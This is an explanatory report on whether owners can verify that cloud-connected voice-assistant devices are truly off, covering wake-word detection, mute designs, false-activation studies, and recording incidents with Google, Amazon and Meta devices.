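# Can users verify that a cloud-connected AI device is off or not listening?

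## What does "off" mean for a device that answers when called?

Smart speakers, smart glasses, earbuds, watches and AI pendants have microphones, and some have cameras. They connect to a company's servers over the internet. Many run a voice assistant, a program that answers spoken requests, such as Amazon's Alexa, Apple's Siri or Google's Gemini for Home. The device picks up the request, and the company's servers (the "cloud") do much of the processing, because a small speaker lacks the computing power. *Unacceptable, where is my privacy?* (Schönherr, Golla and colleagues, 2020) cites a company figure that Amazon had sold more than 100 million devices with Alexa built in by 2019.

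An assistant that answers when called must have its microphone running before anyone addresses it. This makes "off" ambiguous. An owner may assume that a silent speaker is not listening, while its maker uses "off" to mean only that no audio is leaving the house. More strictly, an off-state is a condition in which a device should not capture, process or send anything about its surroundings. It is verifiable if someone other than the maker can check it without relying on the maker's word.

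### From the microphone to the server

Amazon's *Alexa Privacy and Data Handling Overview* (2018), written for business customers, describes the whole route of a spoken request to an Amazon Echo, a smart speaker. Its example is "Alexa, what is the weather in Menlo Park?"

The microphone turns sound into a stream of numbers, typically 16,000 a second. A program writes them into a ring buffer, a small block of temporary memory in which new samples overwrite the oldest. Under Amazon's *Wake Word Verification Requirements*, a specification for companies that build Alexa into their own products, at least two other programs can read this buffer: the wake-word detector and the software that communicates with the server. Amazon states that an Echo writes none of this audio to permanent storage. The buffer is short; Google's *Data security and privacy on devices that work with Assistant* describes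 the snippets that Google's own devices process as "a few seconds" long.

The wake word is the phrase, such as "Alexa" or "Hey Siri", that a device listens for before it starts recording a request. Apple's *Hey Siri* describes one detector in detail. Software cuts the sound into frames of about a hundredth of a second and passes about twenty at a time to a small neural network. For each frame, the network estimates the probability of each of about twenty sounds: the successive pieces of the phrase, silence, and other speech. The software then adds up these estimates in the order the pieces should occur, allowing for how long each usually lasts, to produce a running score that peaks just after someone finishes the phrase. If the score passes a threshold, the device wakes. On an iPhone, a low-power auxiliary processor runs this test all day with a small network. If the score passes the threshold,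 the auxiliary processor wakes the main processor, which repeats the test with a larger network.

A low threshold makes the device respond to sounds that merely resemble the wake word, while a high one makes it miss the wake word when its owner says it. Schönherr and colleagues read the threshold values out of a first-generation Echo after gaining full control of its software. The detector scored each candidate from 0 to 1. A score above 0.57 counted as the wake word, but the threshold dropped to 0.43 while the Echo was playing music or in a call. A score between 0.1 and the threshold counted as a near miss, and the Echo neither turned on its light nor sent any audio. Since no threshold removes both kinds of error, every such device will have some false activations, in which it starts recording although nobody said the wake word or pressed a button.

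Once the detector accepts a sound as the wake word, the Echo turns on its blue light and streams audio to Amazon. The stream begins half a second before the wake word, which helps the server estimate the background noise but also captures the end of whatever people were saying. A larger detector on the server then checks for the wake word again and, if it doesn't find it, signals the speaker to stop. Schönherr and colleagues found that this exchange took one to two seconds, during which the Echo uploaded at least one to two seconds of sound. The second check therefore shortens the upload after a false activation but doesn't prevent it. When the server also wrongly detected the wake word, the Echo could upload ten seconds or more. Apple now runs its later checks on the device itself if the hardware is recent enough.

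After the check, speech recognition produces several candidate transcripts (such as "watt is the weather in menlo park") and picks the most likely one. Another program reduces the text to an intent, here a request for the weather in a particular place, and sends it to the service that can answer. The data that remains afterwards depends partly on the customer's settings. According to Amazon's *Alexa, Echo Devices, and Your Privacy*, if a customer chooses not to save voice recordings, Amazon still keeps transcripts on its servers for 30 days after the last exchange in a conversation. Deleting the transcripts does not delete records of what Alexa did in response, and Amazon may keep using systems it has already trained on the data.

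The boundary that the wake word marks in this process is less clear than it used to be. Customers who join Alexa+, the newest version of the assistant, get Follow Up Mode by default on compatible devices, which lets them continue without repeating "Alexa". Amazon acknowledges in its *Alexa and Alexa Device FAQs* that the assistant may mistake a remark to someone else in the room for a follow-up request. Google added a similar option to Gemini for Home in April 2026, according to *Gemini for Home Now Lets You Talk Without Saying ‘Hey Google’* (Jungco, 2026). This option, which the owner has to turn on, keeps the microphone active for a few seconds after each reply.

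### Six conditions that people call "off"

The route from microphone to server has several places where it can stop, and people use "off" for nearly all of them.

| Condition | What still has power | What can exist on a server |
|---|---|---|
| Unplugged | Nothing, if the device has no battery | Recordings, transcripts and other records from earlier use |
| Standby, in the sense of EU law | Whatever wakes the device: a timer, a remote-control receiver, an internal sensor; in networked standby, the network connection too | Records from earlier use |
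| Muted | Processor, network connection and lights; under a software mute, the microphone as well | Records from earlier use, and reports that need no microphone, such as volume or the current song |
| Waiting for the wake word | Microphone, buffer, detector and network connection | Records from earlier use, and on some models signals that someone is nearby |
| Recording but not sending | Microphone, processor and local memory | Nothing new until an upload, then the recording |
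| Sending | Everything | The new recording, its transcript, the intent and the action taken |

Unplugging is the only kind of "off" with a plain physical meaning, and it isn't an option for glasses, watches and pendants, which run on batteries. Cutting the power stops new capture but does not delete the records the company already has.

"Standby" has incompatible meanings in EU energy law and in Google's description of its assistant. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2023/826* (2023), an energy-saving law that covers audio speakers, defines off mode as a condition in which equipment is connected to the mains but does nothing except indicate that it is off and guard against electrical interference. Equipment in off mode may draw up to 0.50 watts. Standby mode also allows other functions, including an internal sensor that wakes the equipment, and in networked standby a signal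 from the network can wake it. A microphone with a wake-word detector could plausibly count as such a sensor, because the definition depends on the sensor's function, not on what it detects. The law does not require a speaker to have an off mode if it has a standby mode or another state that uses equally little power. When Google writes that its assistant waits "in standby mode", it means that the microphone is running and the device is processing sound to detect "Hey Google".

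Mute also works in different ways. In a hardware mute, a circuit cuts the microphone's power or signal, and no program can restore it. In a software mute, the microphone keeps running and a program ignores or discards its output. Amazon says the button on an Echo disconnects power to the microphones, but acknowledges that muted microphones on its Echo Buds earbuds stay powered because noise reduction needs them. Google says its microphone switch pauses the processing of sound snippets, but that description doesn't specify how the switch is wired. Consumer Reports' *How to Set Up a Smart Speaker for Privacy* explains that Apple's HomePod speaker has no physical mute button, so its owner tells it to stop listening by voice or in an app.

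A speaker waiting for its wake word is not off, even if no audio leaves it. Supported Echo models may use ultrasound to detect whether someone is in the room, sending the result to Amazon's servers but keeping the sound itself on the device. Schönherr and colleagues found that their Echo compared incoming audio with stored "fingerprints" of advertisements, so that a commercial containing the word "Alexa" would not activate it, and periodically uploaded the matches. They warned that Amazon could use such data to build profiles of people's viewing.

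Recording without sending is an ordinary product feature. Local Voice Control lets some Echo devices carry out simple requests, such as switching on a lamp, while the internet connection is down. When the connection returns, the device uploads the recording of the request. Another option, "Do Not Send Voice Recordings", kept audio on the device altogether. Amazon withdrew it on March 28, 2025, because its new generative AI features rely on the cloud. SecurityWeek's *Amazon Ends Little-Used Privacy Feature That Let Echo Users Opt Out* reports that only three models had offered the option and that Amazon put its use at under 0.03 percent of customers.

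### Four threat models

Whether a mute button or a light is good evidence that a device isn't listening depends on who might want to listen and what they can do. Security researchers call a description of these a threat model, and four threat models cover most worries about AI devices at home.

In the mildest case, the maker is honest and wants "off" to mean off, but its product sometimes fails, for example by mistaking other sounds for its wake word. *PowerCut and Obfuscator* (2018), a study of protective add-ons for the Google Home Mini and the Echo Dot, calls these false activations a "perceived" privacy threat and reserves "actual" for hacked speakers. The labels are unfortunate, because a conversation recorded by mistake still reaches the server. In this case, though, the product's own lights, menus and history pages are useful evidence, because the maker wants them to be right.

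A maker that profits from data poses a different problem. *Physically-intuitive Privacy and Security* (Do, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "honest but curious" for companies that stay within the law and normal business practice but have strong reasons to collect as much data as they can. Such a company doesn't need to record people secretly. It can change a default, add a listening mode or retire a local option, and announce each step. Its customers have to watch for changes in what "off" means, because the button may stay the same.

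A remote attacker who controls a device's software can do anything the software can do, including lifting a software-enforced mute or keeping a software-controlled light dark. The attacker can't rewire the device, so it matters whether a circuit or code controls the mute and the light.

Someone who has altered the hardware, such as a previous owner, a repairer or a member of the household, faces no such limit. In *An Analysis of Amazon Echo's Network Behavior*, Janak, Tseng and colleagues (2021) connected a cable to the debugging contacts under a first-generation Echo, started it from a memory card and added their own certificate, after which the speaker accepted their laptop as if it were Amazon's server. A hostile person with the same access could install a recorder or bridge a mute circuit. Do and colleagues exclude physical access from their threat model, and a maker's ordinary privacy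 controls offer little protection against it.

### Why listening is easier to prove than its absence

A single recording of a private conversation on a server proves that the device was listening, but no number of clean tests can prove that a speaker captures nothing while muted. That claim covers every moment and every route by which sound could leave the device, and tests cover only some of them.

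An observer who watches a speaker's network traffic for a week and sees no upload cannot rule out that the speaker stored audio to send on the eighth day. Janak and colleagues found that an Echo keeps a permanent encrypted connection to Amazon, so the observer cannot use an absence of network traffic as a test either. Amazon also updates the detection software on its devices automatically, so a finding about one version may not hold for the next.

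A device could behave well only while someone is testing it. The EU's standby regulation addresses this risk for electricity use by banning equipment that detects test conditions and alters its performance to get better results.

Examining the device's mechanism instead of its history avoids this problem. A microphone without power cannot capture speech at any time, whatever the software does, and an engineer can open the device and measure whether the circuit really removes the power. Where the control is in software, the engineer needs to know which program the device is running. A chip may be able to supply a signed statement of that, known as attestation. Both approaches still rely on assumptions, such as that the user's speaker matches the one in the laboratory.

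### Trust, and what each person can check

Do and colleagues define trust as users' confidence that a device's privacy and security functions work as they expect. Users can therefore trust a control that fails or distrust one that works. The researchers note that people distrust mute buttons even when the buttons fully block the microphone, because pressing one does not show how it works. Many owners unplug the speaker instead and put up with the wait when it restarts. Verification requires a check that could fail. Saying "Alexa" to a muted speaker can reveal a broken button if the maker is honest, but it cannot detect a remote attacker, because a speaker that records secretly would also stay quiet. Opaque tape over a camera protects against both a broken control and a remote attacker, and anyone can see that it is there.

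Owners can pull a plug, watch a light, turn on a tone that sounds whenever an Echo sends audio, or play back the recordings in their account. The account history is good for finding false activations, but the maker keeps that record, so it won't show anything the maker or an attacker leaves out.

Experts can learn more by monitoring a device's network traffic. For *A Smart Home is No Castle* (2017), researchers asked an Echo three questions, three times each, and saw a burst of encrypted traffic to one Amazon address every time. The traffic revealed when someone was using the speaker but not what they said. A later study, *Tracking, Profiling, and Ad Targeting in the Alexa Echo Smart Speaker Ecosystem* (2022), used a custom router to identify which companies' servers the devices contacted, again without reading the contents. To read them, both Janak's and Schönherr's groups had to break into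 the speaker, so they were examining a modified unit. Schönherr's group confirmed that their Echo sent microphone audio only while its light was on. Traffic patterns suggested the same for the other brands they tested except Xiaomi, whose speaker appeared to upload near matches to its wake word with the light off. Because the test could reveal such a failure, it counts as verification in the full sense.

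Bystanders are the least able to tell whether a device is listening. Visitors have no login or app, and they may not know that a blue light on an Echo means it is sending audio and a red light means it is muted, or that a flashing red light on Amazon's smart glasses means they are muted. But smart speakers respond to anyone who says the wake word, and a guest's recording goes into the owner's account, where only the owner can play or delete it.

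## When have devices recorded while their owners thought they were inactive?

In October 2026, several owners of Ray-Ban Meta smart glasses found recordings in the companion app of conversations they had not addressed to the assistant. Wearers normally start the assistant by saying "Hey Meta", and these owners believed the glasses saved nothing until then. Owners of smart speakers had made similar discoveries in 2017 and 2018. The causes varied, and so did how much each maker was willing to explain.

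### Ray-Ban Meta glasses, October 2026

Keverenge (2026) reported the complaints in *Big surprise* on October 13. Most of the detail comes from one owner, who posted in two Reddit forums. The owner said that saved audio and transcripts of ordinary conversations appeared in the Meta AI app, even though the owner had switched off "Respond without Hey Meta". A notification light inside the frame also sometimes came on during normal conversation. The owner had seen the same behavior on three pairs of glasses, from the second and third generations, and dated it to a recent firmware update.

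Several other people replied that their glasses had also activated for no apparent reason. Keverenge noted that there were few reports, that Android Authority had not reproduced the behavior and that nothing suggested it was widespread. A single defective microphone is unlikely to explain activations on three pairs. But one person wore all three, so the fault could be in the firmware, that person's account or Meta's servers.

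Press accounts differ on whether any setting prevented the recordings. According to TechRadar's *Some Ray-Ban Meta users are fuming*, turning off voice activation seemed to solve the problem. But Schoon (2026), in *Meta says it has fixed an issue*, reported that some affected owners had not enabled the wake word. If Schoon is right, a misheard "Hey Meta" cannot explain every case, because the detector should not have been able to start a recording on those glasses.

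Before publishing, Android Authority asked Meta whether it knew of the reports, whether an update could be responsible and what happens to audio from an unintended activation. Within hours, Meta replied in two sentences that the "issue has been resolved" and that people can review and delete their voice logs in the settings. A week later, Arntz (2026) pointed out in *Meta glasses caught recording conversations without wake phrase* that Meta had still not disclosed the cause, how many people were affected or what happened to the audio.

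When asked about unprompted recordings, Meta acknowledged an issue and said it had done something about it. The headline of TechSpot's *Meta's smart glasses were recording conversations without the wake phrase, company admits* (2026) goes further than Meta's statement, and the article itself says that Meta never explained what happened. Without an explanation, owners cannot test the repair, because a few weeks without new log entries could mean either that the company fixed the fault or that the fault is rare.

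The advice from Meta's support staff did not help much either. According to TechSpot, they told the owner to disable microphone and camera permissions, turn off a feature called Wear Detection, delete the voice history and stop automatic updates. The owner objected that this would disable the product's main functions without addressing the problem. Deleting the history would also have removed the owner's only evidence. Arntz advises against stopping updates because an owner who does so may miss the repair and later security fixes.

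### The lawsuits over Meta's glasses

On October 19, six days after the first report, a California man sued Meta in the federal court for the Northern District of California (*Subia v. Meta Platforms, Inc.*). *Meta AI Glasses Lawsuit* (Levine, 2026) summarizes his complaint. He says he bought his glasses at a LensCrafters store in Sacramento in January 2026, understanding that they recorded only when he activated them, and wore them every day, including during conversations with family, friends, doctors and financial institutions. He alleges that the glasses captured such conversations without the wake phrase and that the conversations now appear in his account's Voice Activity Log.

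The suit relies on the California Invasion of Privacy Act, the state's law against wiretapping and eavesdropping, and seeks $5,000 per violation. It proposes a class of California buyers whose conversations the glasses recorded in this way. As of November 27, Meta had not filed a response and the court had not certified a class. The suit's claims remain allegations. The complaint concedes that the cause of the recordings is unknown, and it relies on the same user reports that the press had covered as evidence of a wider pattern.

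According to the complaint, the glasses are designed to stay inactive until the wearer says "Hey Meta", which switches on the microphone, camera and AI software. Many owners probably think they work this way, but the microphone must already be on to detect the phrase. The dispute is about what the glasses saved and sent after they should have discarded it.

Human reviewers may also hear unintended recordings. According to a Meta help page quoted in the complaint, the company may use machine learning and "trained reviewers" to process stored voice interactions to improve its products. Nobody has shown that reviewers heard any of the October recordings.

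An earlier suit concerning human reviewers, *Beltran et al v. Meta Platforms Inc* (2026), filed in March, accuses Meta of deceptive marketing for advertising its glasses as "designed for privacy" and "controlled by you". The complaint alleges that when a wearer presses the button or says "Hey Meta", the glasses send video and audio through the wearer's phone to Meta's servers and to an outside company, Sama. Contractors in Nairobi had told reporters that Meta's footage included people using bathrooms, getting dressed and having sex. Gioino (2026) also described reports that human annotators had seen people undressing. In September, *‘Feeding the beast’* (Hong, 2026) covered another suit, which alleges that Meta used the glasses to train AI.

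According to the complaint in *Beltran*, the wearers knew they had started the camera but were mistaken about who would see what it recorded. The plaintiff in *Subia* says he did not know the glasses were recording. A better wake-word detector would address only the complaint in *Subia*.

### The Google Home Mini, October 2017

Nine years earlier, Google gave far more information about a fault in one of its speakers. Artem Russakovskii of the website Android Police received a Home Mini, a small $50 speaker, at Google's launch event on October 4, 2017, and put it in his bathroom. He already owned seven other smart speakers. By his account, which Zeus News carries in full, they mistook another sound for their wake word about once or twice every few days, and he expected the Mini to do the same.

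Instead it started recording thousands of times a day. Its four lights flashed each time, but he was not looking at them. Two days after the launch he turned on a television nearby, and the Mini began waking several times a minute and replying that it did not understand. By chance he had learned the day before that Google keeps an online history of Assistant recordings. He opened it and found thousands of entries going back to the day he set up the Mini, each with a time and a play button. When he went back to the speaker, he found he could activate it by knocking on the wall.

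He wrote to Google on the afternoon of Friday, October 6. That evening a company representative collected the speaker, and an engineer began examining it. By Sunday, Google had found that the touch panel on some units was registering touches that nobody had made. Holding a finger on top of the Mini started the assistant without the wake word, so these false touches could trigger recordings. The history logged the audio accurately but wrongly listed the wake word as the cause of every recording.

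Google had already released an update on October 7 that made all Minis ignore a long press. It said that the fault affected only units handed out at its own events, not those customers had ordered, and that it had deleted the recordings from long presses between October 4 and October 7. *Eavesdropping Google Home Mini Units Are Igniting Privacy Concerns* (Darrow, 2017) reports the same limits. Russakovskii estimated that the event units included 4,000 from promotional pop-up shops, while Google described the number as small.

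On October 11 the company went further and permanently removed every function of the top panel, including the taps that paused music and silenced alarms. It said it wanted customers to have "complete peace of mind" (Android Police, 2017). In December an update restored some of those functions through a long press on the side of the speaker (MacRumors, 2017), but it did not restore the top panel.

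Owners could check part of this repair by pressing the top of an updated Mini. If it did not respond, a touch there no longer started the assistant. The claim about deletion was harder to check, because owners could see that the entries had gone from their history but not whether copies remained elsewhere on Google's servers.

### The Echo that sent a conversation to a contact, May 2018

A family in Portland, Oregon, used Alexa devices to control their heating, lights and security system. In May 2018 one of the husband's employees in Seattle called to say he thought someone had hacked their device. He had received an audio file of the couple discussing hardwood floors, according to AP's *Amazon* (2018). The family unplugged everything and contacted Amazon. Engadget's *Amazon Echo recorded a conversation and sent it to a random contact* (2018) quotes the wife, whom the press identified only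 as Danielle, telling the television station KIRO that Amazon's engineers had gone through the logs and found what she had described.

In a statement that Fortune (2018) printed, Amazon admitted the incident and said the Echo woke because a word in the background resembled "Alexa". The Echo then mistook part of the conversation for a request to send a message, and asked aloud who should receive it. It matched another part to a name in the couple's contact list, and asked aloud whether that was the right person. Finally, it interpreted something else they said as "right". Amazon called such events extremely rare and said it was looking for ways to make them even rarer.

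On this account, the Echo's software worked as designed but made four recognition errors in a row, whereas the Home Mini had a faulty touch panel. The Echo's two spoken questions were supposed to catch mistakes, but they could do so only if the couple heard them and the Echo understood the answers. Understanding the answers required the same speech recognition that had just failed. The couple evidently did not notice the questions, since they learned of the message from the man who received it.

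Schönherr and colleagues say Amazon introduced a second wake-word check on its servers in May 2017, a year before the incident. If that check was in use on this Echo, it must also have accepted the background word as "Alexa".

Danielle told KIRO that she could no longer trust the Echo and was "never plugging that device in again," according to WHYY's *Amazon Echo recorded and sent couple’s conversation*.

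### How often speakers misheard their wake words

The Portland case became news because of what followed the false activation, but false activations themselves are common enough that Google warns of them in its help pages. Google says Assistant may respond to a noise resembling "Hey Google" or to an accidental press. It suggests saying "Hey Google, that wasn't for you", which deletes the recording from the owner's history, but the owner has to notice the activation first.

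In 2020, Schönherr and colleagues counted false activations under controlled conditions. They placed 11 smart speakers from eight manufacturers in a soundproof chamber, about a meter from a loudspeaker, and taped a light sensor over each smart speaker's indicator light. The loudspeaker played 24-hour samples. Five came from American television series, four from news programs and four from collections of recorded speech that engineers use to train and test speech recognition. The researchers played every sample twice because the same recording did not always produce the same reactions.

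Whenever a device's indicator light came on, the researchers replayed the ten seconds around that moment ten times to confirm the reaction. Two people then independently checked that nobody in the recording had said the wake word. The researchers also excluded activations triggered by similar words, such as "Alexander" for "Alexa" or "computerized" for "Computer".

The table gives the results for the speakers that were listening for English wake words. The right-hand column separately shows the results for one of the 13 samples, which consists of recordings of real dinner parties in people's homes.

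| Wake word and speaker | False activations in 312 hours of audio | Average interval | Of these, in 24 hours of dinner parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Cortana" or "Hey Cortana" (Harman Kardon Invoke) | 198 | 1.6 hours | 1 |
| "Alexa" (Echo Dot) | 100 | 3.1 hours | 1 |
| "Computer" (Echo Dot) | 80 | 3.9 hours | 3 |
| "Amazon" (Echo Dot) | 67 | 4.7 hours | 10 |
| "Echo" (Echo Dot) | 43 | 7.3 hours | 0 |
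| "OK Google" or "Hey Google" (Home Mini) | 23 | 14 hours | 7 |
| "Hey Siri" (HomePod) | 9 | 35 hours | 1 |

Some totals in the paper's text are slightly lower, but they match these when the dinner parties are excluded. The intervals make the speakers look slightly worse than a single playing would, because a reaction counted if it occurred in either of the two playings.

The dinner party audio is the study's closest match to the sound in a home when the television is off. The Echo Dot set to "Alexa" reacted once in that sample, compared with an average of nearly eight times a day across all 13 samples. The Home Mini reacted seven times, compared with an average of fewer than two. One day of audio is too little to establish a rate for conversation, but it shows that counts based on television may be too high or too low for a household that mostly talks.

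Most of the errors came from phrases that sounded like wake words, such as "a lesson" for "Alexa", "commuter" for "Computer", "OK, cool" for "OK Google" and "a city" for "Hey Siri". Names also caused errors; for example, "Montana" set off Cortana. Sounds other than speech rarely activated a speaker. A ringing telephone in one series activated the speaker listening for "Amazon", and a car horn in *The Simpsons* activated the one listening for "Alexa", but six hours of assorted environmental noise activated none of the speakers.

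The errors also tended to repeat. With the Amazon and Google speakers, about three quarters of the sounds that caused a false activation did so again in at least four of the ten replays. A family that keeps using the same phrase near the same speaker could therefore activate it repeatedly by accident.

In roughly half of the false activations, depending on the wake word, the server also wrongly accepted the sound as the wake word, which leads to a longer upload. Microsoft's server rejected a much larger share. The Cortana speaker had by far the most sensitive detector in the test, but only 8 of its 197 false activations passed the cloud check. The number of times a speaker lights up is therefore a poor guide to how much it uploads.

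#### Predicting which words will cause an error

The researchers also tried to find such words systematically. Linguists call the smallest units of sound in speech phones, and a pronouncing dictionary lists the phones in each word. Schönherr's group measured how far a word is from a wake word with a weighted edit distance:

L = (s × S + d × D + i × I) / N

S is the number of phones that must be replaced to turn one into the other, D the number deleted, I the number inserted, and N the total number of phones. The factors s, d and i weight each kind of change. To fit them, the group played the speakers 50,000 English words, each in ten versions read by synthetic voices, and recorded 826 activations. A refined version of the formula also accounts for which phones are involved, since a vowel is more easily mistaken for another vowel than for a consonant.

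When the method gave different weights to different sound changes, 32 of the 100 words closest to "Computer" activated the speaker, compared with 17 when it counted every change equally. In the final fit, replacing a speech sound had a weight of 1.46, deleting one 1.30 and inserting one only 0.24. Extra sounds therefore do little to prevent an error, and a longer phrase can trigger the speaker if part of it roughly resembles the wake word. In transcripts of the dinner parties, the method identified "fresh parmesan" as a trigger for "Amazon" and "my cereal" as one for "Hey Siri".

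Both the wake word and the language spoken around a device affect how often it records by mistake. The Mandarin word for "big brother", *dàgē*, often activated the speaker listening for "Echo". In German, devices easily confused "am Sonntag" ("on Sunday"), a common phrase in weather forecasts, with "Amazon". Schönherr's group recommended two-word wake words because adding "Hey" takes the user almost no effort. The group found no notable difference between male and female voices.

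#### What the counts can still support

At about the same time, Dubois and colleagues played 134 hours of television to English-speaking smart speakers and detected activations using a webcam, image recognition and network traffic. Schönherr and colleagues say the results agree with their own. So two groups using different methods found that smart speakers of that period regularly recorded people who had not addressed them.

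The speakers in this table ran software from 2019 and 2020, and Microsoft has since abandoned voice control through Cortana. The counts therefore cannot establish the error rate of a speaker sold in 2026. They also do not cover follow-up listening.

The method could also miss uploads, because the researchers counted an activation only when a speaker's light came on. Xiaomi's was the one speaker that appeared to upload audio without lighting up, and they could detect this only because they were recording network traffic at the same time.

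### Causes, discoverers and mute switches

| Case | Cause | Who discovered it, and how | Would a hardware mute, switched on, have stopped it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home Mini, 2017 | Bug: a touch panel that registered touches nobody made | A reviewer, from the speaker's odd replies and then his online history | Yes |
| Echo in Portland, 2018 | Misheard wake word, then three more recognition errors | The person who received the recording | Yes |
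| Speakers in the laboratory, 2020 | Misheard wake words | Researchers, with sensors on the indicator lights | Yes |
| Xiaomi speaker, 2020 | Apparently by design: uploads of near matches for a second check | Researchers, from network traffic | Yes |
| Footage from Meta's glasses, 2026 (alleged) | Data shared after a recording that the wearer had started | Contractors who described it to reporters | No |
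| Ray-Ban Meta recordings, 2026 | Unknown; Meta calls the issue resolved | Owners, in their voice logs | Yes, if the glasses had one |

A hardware mute switch would have prevented five of these six cases, because each of the five began with a working microphone. That includes the Ray-Ban Meta recordings, although nobody outside Meta knows what went wrong. The exception is the footage that reviewers watched, because the wearers wanted to record and a mute switch would have stopped only the sound.

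None of the reports describes a muted device that recorded. The owners had left their devices waiting for a wake word so they could use them by voice. To avoid these incidents, they would have had to mute the device whenever they were not about to use it, which would remove most of a voice assistant's appeal. In an earlier interview study cited by Schönherr and colleagues, owners gave this reason for not using the mute button, along with doubts about whether it worked. The cases are therefore evidence about devices waiting for a wake word, and reveal almost nothing about whether mute circuits can be trusted.

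In these cases, no maker announced the problem before someone outside the company noticed it. Each discovery depended on a spoken reply, a light, an unexpected file or a log entry. Logs matter most here, but customers' access to them varied. In 2020, Amazon and Google let customers play back their recordings and marked those caused by false activations. Microsoft did not mark them. Apple let customers delete their recordings but not hear them, so a HomePod owner could not have discovered the problem the way Russakovskii did.

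Many owners with a log never open it. Schönherr and colleagues describe a survey of 116 smart speaker users in which almost half did not know that the company stored their recordings, and few had ever deleted one. Visitors have no log to check. The employee in Seattle could alert the Portland family only because the Echo happened to select a contact who knew them well enough to call.

The table includes no deliberate attacks or undisclosed sensors, and owners would be unlikely to detect either in the ways that exposed these cases. An attacker would keep the light off and the recordings out of the owner's account. An owner who does not know that a product contains a microphone has no reason to look for recordings from it. A list of incidents therefore overrepresents accidents on devices whose makers kept usable records, and brands that journalists write about.

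The public reports don't show how often Meta's camera glasses record unprompted. They came from a handful of people, while the *Subia* complaint puts sales at more than seven million pairs in a year, according to Levine. The fault may have affected only those people, or also many thousands of wearers who have never looked at their voice logs. Only Meta has the data to determine how many were affected.

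## Does a mute switch disconnect the microphone?

On some devices it does. The mute button on Amazon's Echo Flex appears to cut power to its microphones, and Apple says that closing a recent MacBook disconnects the microphone and that no software can reverse this. Other devices mute only in software. The buttons and icons look alike, so users can't tell from them which kind of mute a device has.

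### From an app setting to a broken wire

The weakest mute is a setting in an app. Owners of Amazon's Echo Buds can mute the microphones with a slider on their phone, according to Amazon's *Mute the Microphone on Echo Buds with the Alexa App*. The microphones stay powered, so the setting protects the owner only if the maker is honest, the software works and no attacker controls it.

A physical mute button is no stronger than a software mute if it only sends a signal to the firmware, the low-level software that controls a device's chips. The Sonos One speaker has such a button. In the Sonos Community forum thread *Sonos app can turn a disabled Sonos One microphone back on*, a user complained that the app could reverse muting done at the speaker. A reply on the company's behalf acknowledged that the button does not break the circuit, but said that the microphones share power with the microphone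 light and so cannot run while it is dark. Software still controls that power, so an attacker who controls the software could restore it, although the light would come on.

A logic circuit, made of a few simple chips between the button and the microphone, gives stronger protection. The chips run no program, so neither an update nor an intruder can change how they work. The circuit protects against software faults, changes of company policy and remote attackers, provided the main processor has no connection that lets it switch the microphone back on. In *Alexa, are you listening?*, Barnes (2017) described gaining full control of the software on an early Echo and wrote that its mute button was hardwired and that software could not alter it. He had the access a remote attacker would want, which gives the statement some weight, but he made it as a closing remark and reported no test of the button.

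In the strongest design, a mechanical switch physically disconnects the microphone's power or signal line. Its position is visible, and it stays where the owner left it. Purism, a maker of Linux computers, sells phones and laptops with one such "kill switch" for the camera and microphone together. A sliding switch may instead only send a signal to the firmware, so not every sliding switch is a kill switch.

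| Design | Example | What can turn the microphone back on | Protects against |
|---|---|---|---|
| App setting | Echo Buds | The app, the firmware or an attacker who controls either | Ordinary use by an honest maker whose software works |
| Button that firmware obeys | Sonos One | The same | The same |
| Logic circuit | Echo Flex, if the teardown is right | Another press, and possibly a power cut | Software faults, policy changes and remote attackers |
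| Mechanical switch in the line | Home Assistant Voice | Moving the switch | The same, and power cuts |

None of these designs protects against someone who has altered the hardware.

### What a software mute can let through

Software mutes can vary a lot between video-call apps. *Are You Really Muted?* (Yang, West and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 223 users of these apps and then examined what the apps did. About half the participants (111) believed that an app does not access the microphone while muted, and 173 said it should have access only when the user is in a meeting and unmuted.

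The researchers studied ten apps on Windows, macOS and Linux, counting Microsoft's Teams and Skype as one. They intercepted the apps' requests to the operating system for audio, because the system's records show only that an app has opened the microphone, not whether it is reading audio.

When a user pressed mute in an app running in a web browser, the browser stopped sending sound to the app and turned off its microphone indicator. Most apps installed on Windows or macOS kept their access to the microphone but read only status signals, including one that shows whether the microphone is picking up silence. The researchers assumed that Zoom uses this signal to warn people who talk while muted. Teams and Skype bypass the usual Windows interface, so the researchers could not determine what those apps did while muted. Cisco's Webex read raw audio continuously while muted, just as it did when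 unmuted.

UW–Madison College of Engineering's *Listen up, video conferencing software may be listening even if you're muted* quotes Kassem Fawaz, one of the researchers: "When you're muted, people don't expect these apps to collect data."

The researchers then checked whether anything derived from that audio left the computer. Webex encrypts its traffic, so they captured the data on a Windows 10 computer just before encryption. Once a minute, the muted app sent a Cisco server statistics that included the maximum, average and minimum gain. Gain is the amount by which an app amplifies the microphone's signal. A loud sound needs less amplification, so the minimum gain reflects the loudest moment in that minute. To confirm this, they fed episodes of *Friends* and *The Office* into a muted meeting and found that the gain values closely followed the volume of the soundtrack.

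Three numbers a minute can be used to identify what someone is doing, though not to reproduce speech. Over two months, the researchers played long videos of six activities (music, cooking or eating, talking, dogs barking, typing and cleaning) during muted Webex meetings. They collected more than 180 hours of gain values and trained a small neural network to identify the activity from seven minutes of values at a time.

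The network was 77.8 percent accurate on new videos played 10 to 50 centimeters from the microphone, and 89.0 percent accurate on videos played a meter away, a distance absent from its training data. The reported average of 81.9 percent weights these two results by the length of each test set. Guessing would be right about 17 percent of the time. With only three minutes of data, accuracy was still between 78 and 79 percent.

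The test conditions were in some ways easier than those in a real home, because the researchers used one room and played one activity at a time. They could not test sounds much shorter than a minute, and the network often confused cooking with typing.

Cisco said in a privacy document that Webex did not "monitor or interfere with your meeting traffic or content". Yang and colleagues concluded that their findings contradicted this and reported them to Cisco, which was working on the problem in February 2022. The case fits the model of an honest but curious company, because Webex sent no recordings of muted users, only performance statistics that happened to reveal what they were doing.

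The researchers proposed that operating systems should enforce muting, as browsers already do. The app would ask the operating system to stop the microphone audio, and the system's microphone indicator would go out only if the system had stopped it. That would protect users from the app, but protecting them from an attacker who controls the operating system requires a hardware circuit.

### Inside the Echo Flex

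The Echo Flex is a small speaker that plugs into a wall socket. Its mute button glows red, but anyone who can eavesdrop through the speaker might also be able to fake the red light. So the hardware blogger Electronupdate opened a Flex to find out what the button does, and Hackaday reported the results in 2021.

The chips near the button carry codes such as "ICFJ" and "VC74", but identifying them by these codes requires trusting the label. Electronupdate removed the casings and identified the chips from the silicon inside as a Schmitt trigger, a flip-flop and a NAND gate, which are among the simplest parts in digital electronics.

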